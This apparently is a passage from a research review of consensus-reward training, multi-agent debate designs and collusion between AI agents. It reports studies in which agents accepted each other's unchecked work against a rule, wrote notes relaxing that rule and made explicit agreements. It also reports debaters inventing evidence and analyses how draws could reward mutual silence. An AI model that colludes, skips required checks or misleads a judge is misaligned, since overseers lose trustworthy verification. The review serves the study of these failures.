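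To test this, they used the same responses to calculate the weight changes that majority rewards and an answer key would each produce. They compared the directions of the two changes by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. After correcting for sampling noise, they could not distinguish the cosine from 1 in any of the five models.

They then corrupted the answer key in two ways. Reversing a random 20% of the rewards left the cosine at about 1. Rewarding the shortest wrong responses and withholding the reward from the longest right ones, also 20% in total, lowered it to 0.29. When this second method reversed about 31% of the rewards, the cosine fell to −0.13, so training would have pushed the model slightly away from the right answers.

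Training on some questions can also improve answers to others. Before training, a small model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard test problems. After 20 steps of majority-reward training on other problems, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as fresh sampling alone would correct. In a similar result from He and colleagues, a model trained on problems it mostly got wrong began to solve two other problems.

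Training on the answer key still produced a better model than training on the majority reward. On 500 test problems, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with the majority reward and to 84.5% with the answer key. On the training problems, the gap between the majority reward and true accuracy widened from 9 to 15 points in the majority-reward run but barely changed in the answer-key run. The majority-reward model's samples increasingly agreed on wrong answers, even though each update looked nearly ideal.

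Small shared errors can accumulate over a long training run. Wilson and colleagues found that errors from different training steps had a slight common direction, in runs of only 20 steps. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes collapse to a direction that many problems share. Removing that direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. The risk grew with the number of training problems and with the model's initial uncertainty. Models that started confident never collapsed, but a confident model can also remain wrong.

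### Training on the outcome of a discussion

A discussion can supply the majority answer in place of independent samples. Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*, train a model on the consensus of its own discussions. Several copies answer a question, criticise their own and one another's reasoning, and revise. They stop when they agree or reach a limit on rounds, in which case a vote decides. The model then practises answering alone, and each response earns

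reward = 2 × match + 0.5 × format + 0.5 × e^(−length/120),

where "match" is 1 if the answer equals the consensus and 0 otherwise, "format" scores the layout, and length is in tokens. The trained model replaces the old one in the next round of discussions.

The paper describes the first term as answer correctness, but the reward doesn't use an answer key. Suppose two responses are each 100 tokens long and correctly formatted. If the consensus is wrong, the response that repeats it earns about 2.72, and a correct response earns 0.72.

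After the first round of training, six small models gained an average of 8.9 points over their original versions on GSM-Plus, a harder variant of the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. Most of this gain was available without training, since the trained models beat a discussion among three copies of the original model by only 2.4 points. Their practical advantage is that they need only a single response instead of a discussion. The main comparisons don't include training on a plain vote, so they don't show how much the discussion contributed.

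A second round of training added little. Models with at least 7 billion parameters gained at most 0.8 points and more often lost between 0.4 and 1.4. The smallest model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, lost 0.9 points on GSM8K and 2.8 on GSM-Plus, though it still scored well above its starting level. Srivastava and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier abilities, and warn that it could make small models collapse. Sampling at a lower temperature kept the models closer to their earlier versions and recovered up to 76% of the loss.

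These losses could come from forgetting or from the models becoming more confident in shared errors, since both lower accuracy. Distinguishing them would require tracking how often the consensus was wrong and how many copies supported it. The method stops when accuracy on validation questions levels off, so a developer with no answers would not know when to stop.

### Competing, agreeing and collaborating

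Designers can also encourage agreement through prompts. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) compares three sets of instructions for a pair of models. In the competitive version, each model tries to maximize the probability that a judge picks its assigned answer. In the consensus-seeking version, both try to maximize the probability that they agree. In the collaborative version, each tries to add as much information as possible about the true answer by supplying missing evidence, conceding correct points and checking its own claims. The experiments involve no training, so these goals exist only in the prompts and the theory.

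Chen and colleagues prove that competition doesn't guarantee improvement. If a judge ignores the debaters, they have no reason to say anything informative, and nobody gains by changing strategy alone. Chen and colleagues also prove that filtering out disagreements can't help an ideal judge, because a disagreement may carry information. They rank collaboration first, consensus second and competition last.

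The ranking depends heavily on the definitions. Chen and colleagues judge competition by its worst equilibrium and the other two by their best. They also define collaborators as models that aim to be informative about the truth, but a reward would have to produce that behaviour. Rewarding models for information about the right answer would normally require knowing that answer.

The experiments asked pairs of models whether a response by GPT-4 contained a mistake. The tasks covered writing mathematics problems, checking facts and deciding whether a question was answerable. The score is

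F2 = 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*),

where *P* is the share of alarms that were correct and *R* is the share of mistakes the models caught. F2 penalises missed mistakes more heavily than false alarms. The table shows averages over ten runs, in percent. The first model in each pair also acted as judge where the design needed one.

| Pair | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
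|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Consensus helped slightly when the models were similarly good, but when GPT-4o-mini worked with the weaker Mistral model, the pair scored four points below GPT-4o-mini alone. Chen and colleagues found that the stronger model gave up correct judgements to reach early agreement, and that correctness had little to do with which side prevailed. Collaboration recovered part of the loss, but GPT-4o-mini still did better alone.

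Competition did much worse than collaboration, mainly because judges missed mistakes after debaters invented evidence or made overconfident claims. One reason is that models in the competitive design debated even when both had started with the same answer, so one of them had to argue against it. Skipping those debates raised the scores, but not to the level of collaboration.

The choice of score favors the two cooperative designs. In one run on the mathematics task, the collaborative pair of Llama and GPT-4o-mini scored 89.9%. Together with the pair's F1 score, which weighs missed mistakes and false alarms equally, this implies that the pair caught every mistake but that about 36% of its alarms were false. The collaborative and consensus-seeking versions of this pair had F1 scores within 0.2 points of each other across the three tasks.

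### Why a zero-sum reward discourages collusion

The models in these experiments agreed because they were prompted or rewarded to do so. Collusion is different because the models coordinate for joint reward against the designer's purpose. A zero-sum reward discourages this because coordinating can't raise the debaters' total reward. When Kenton and colleagues trained debaters, the two sides' rewards always added up to 1, apart from penalties for length and format, so any deal that raised one side's reward lowered the other's by the same amount.

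*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes two ways debaters could gain a reason not to expose each other. Both might be rewarded when both answers seem good, or both might be penalized when a debate is inconclusive.

Allowing draws can reward debaters for not attacking each other, depending on how many points a draw earns. Suppose a win earns 1 point, a loss earns 0, and two equally skilled debaters who attack each other each win half the time, averaging 0.5 points. If neither attacks, the judge declares a draw. They gain nothing by not attacking if a draw earns each side 0.5 points, but both do better if it earns each side 0.7.

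In a single debate the truce would still be unstable, because attacking a silent opponent pays 1. Repeated play can stabilise it. Suppose each debater responds to an attack by attacking in every later debate, and values each debate at *δ* times the one before it. Silence is then worth at least as much as attacking if

0.7 / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 1 + 0.5*δ* / (1 − *δ*),

which holds when *δ* is at least 0.6. With a draw worth 0.5, it never holds for *δ* below 1. Repetition alone therefore doesn't make collusion profitable in a zero-sum game.

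Sharing weights doesn't give debaters a reward for colluding. Irving and colleagues recommend using one model for both sides because it keeps the debaters equally strong, and training can still score each role separately. But two copies may predict each other more easily or recognise a signal that the judge misses, which would matter if the model had acquired goals beyond winning the current debate. The safety case by Buhl and colleagues assumes that training brings each debater to its best response to the other, and this assumption would fail if a copy deliberately spared its opponent.

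Some designers choose to reward models jointly. In *The Alignment Waltz* (2025), one model answers users and another gives it feedback, and both are trained toward responses that are safe without refusing harmless requests. Cooperation is useful as long as the joint reward measures safety well. But if the reward has a flaw, neither model gains by exposing the other for exploiting it.

### Agents that approve unchecked work

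Few studies directly test collusion between debating models. The closest tests involve peer checking instead of judged debate, and use a game that Shi and colleagues designed in 2026. Two agents each complete a task, exchange short messages, and accept or reject each other's work. An agent may accept only after receiving the other's complete work log, but the log is too long to send, so the rules require both agents to reject every time.

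The reward favors breaking the rule. Both agents see a shared score that rises by 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the work was correct. In the version tested in *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the work was correct in about 87% of cases, so accepting it without the log earned 8.7 points on average, while rejecting it, as the rule required, earned 1.3. The agents rejected at first, learned from the feedback that this was usually scored as wrong, and wrote themselves notes that relaxed the rule. Over ten episodes, both copies of Qwen3.6-27B accepted unchecked work 65% of the time.

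A penalty for accepting faulty work would have to be very large. Suppose a correct verdict pays 1, a wrong one costs 1, and accepting faulty work costs an extra *λ*. If the other agent is right with probability *p*, rejecting pays better only when

*λ* > (4*p* − 2) / (1 − *p*).

The penalty must exceed about 11 at *p* = 0.87 and 36 at *p* = 0.95, because the incentive to skip checking grows as the agents get better at their tasks.

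Luo and colleagues instead trained the agents with a reward for using evidence. An agent lost 1 point for accepting without the log, scored 0 for rejecting without it, and earned 1 point for a correct verdict based on the full log. Joint acceptance of unchecked work fell from 65% to 1%. When the log could be sent, the share of verdicts that were acceptances backed by it rose from 40.5% to 50.5%, so the agents had not simply learned to reject everything.

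In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied what keeps collusion going once it has started. The table shows how often both agents accepted unchecked work.

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never rewarded | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
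| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The reward was necessary to start the behaviour, but memory could sustain it. Replacing one agent ended joint acceptance only because the newcomer followed the rule; the remaining agent still accepted unchecked work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. If the reward continued, joint acceptance often returned, even when the newcomer was a different model.

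Whether this counts as collusion is debatable. Each agent scores more by accepting whatever its partner does, so two agents could break the rule in parallel without coordinating. This reading is supported by the fact that one agent carries on alone. However, Gemini pairs made explicit agreements in 5 of 15 cases and DeepSeek pairs in 4 of 15, while GPT-6-Luna pairs never did. The agents could still check work. Once Cahyono allowed complete logs, they accepted only 2 of 135 deliberately faulty pieces.

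Unlike the players in this game, the debaters in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues have no memory of earlier debates, so a truce between them would have to develop through changes to their weights. Debaters that keep a record of past opponents and verdicts would be more likely to form one.

### Telling collusion from shared error

When neither debater mentions a flaw, the transcript looks the same whether they failed to see it or chose to stay silent. Researchers have to change the conditions of the debate to tell which happened.

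| Test | Shared error | Conformity | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask each model alone about the flaw | Both miss it | At least one may find it | At least one can find it |
| Replace the peers' answers with random ones | The error remains | Models follow the random majority | Coordination should weaken |
| Compare with models that never had a joint reward | The error remains | Conformity remains | Joint silence should be rarer |

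*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) shows why such controls matter. It studied panels of model judges who revised their verdicts after one round of discussion. Asking the judges to reconsider without any contact with each other produced 80% of the increase in unanimity that a full discussion did. When the researchers showed judges random verdicts and attributed them to peers, 410 of 458 changes moved towards the random majority. Reconsideration and copying explain most of the final agreement, which might look like coordination to an observer who saw nothing else.

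Cahyono's results show that removing the reward or replacing an agent's partner can be a misleading test, because a learned habit may persist without the reward and the remaining agent may behave the same way with a new partner. Comparing the agents with others that never received the reward is a clearer test. Testing models alone can also mislead, since a model that conceals a flaw during a debate might conceal it from a researcher too.

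To test directly for collusion in debate, researchers could plant flaws that a critic reliably finds when working alone, then count how often it raises them against a proposer. They could compare critics trained with a zero-sum reward, a joint reward and a large reward for draws. If only the critics that could gain from silence stopped reporting flaws they could still find, shared error could not explain the difference.
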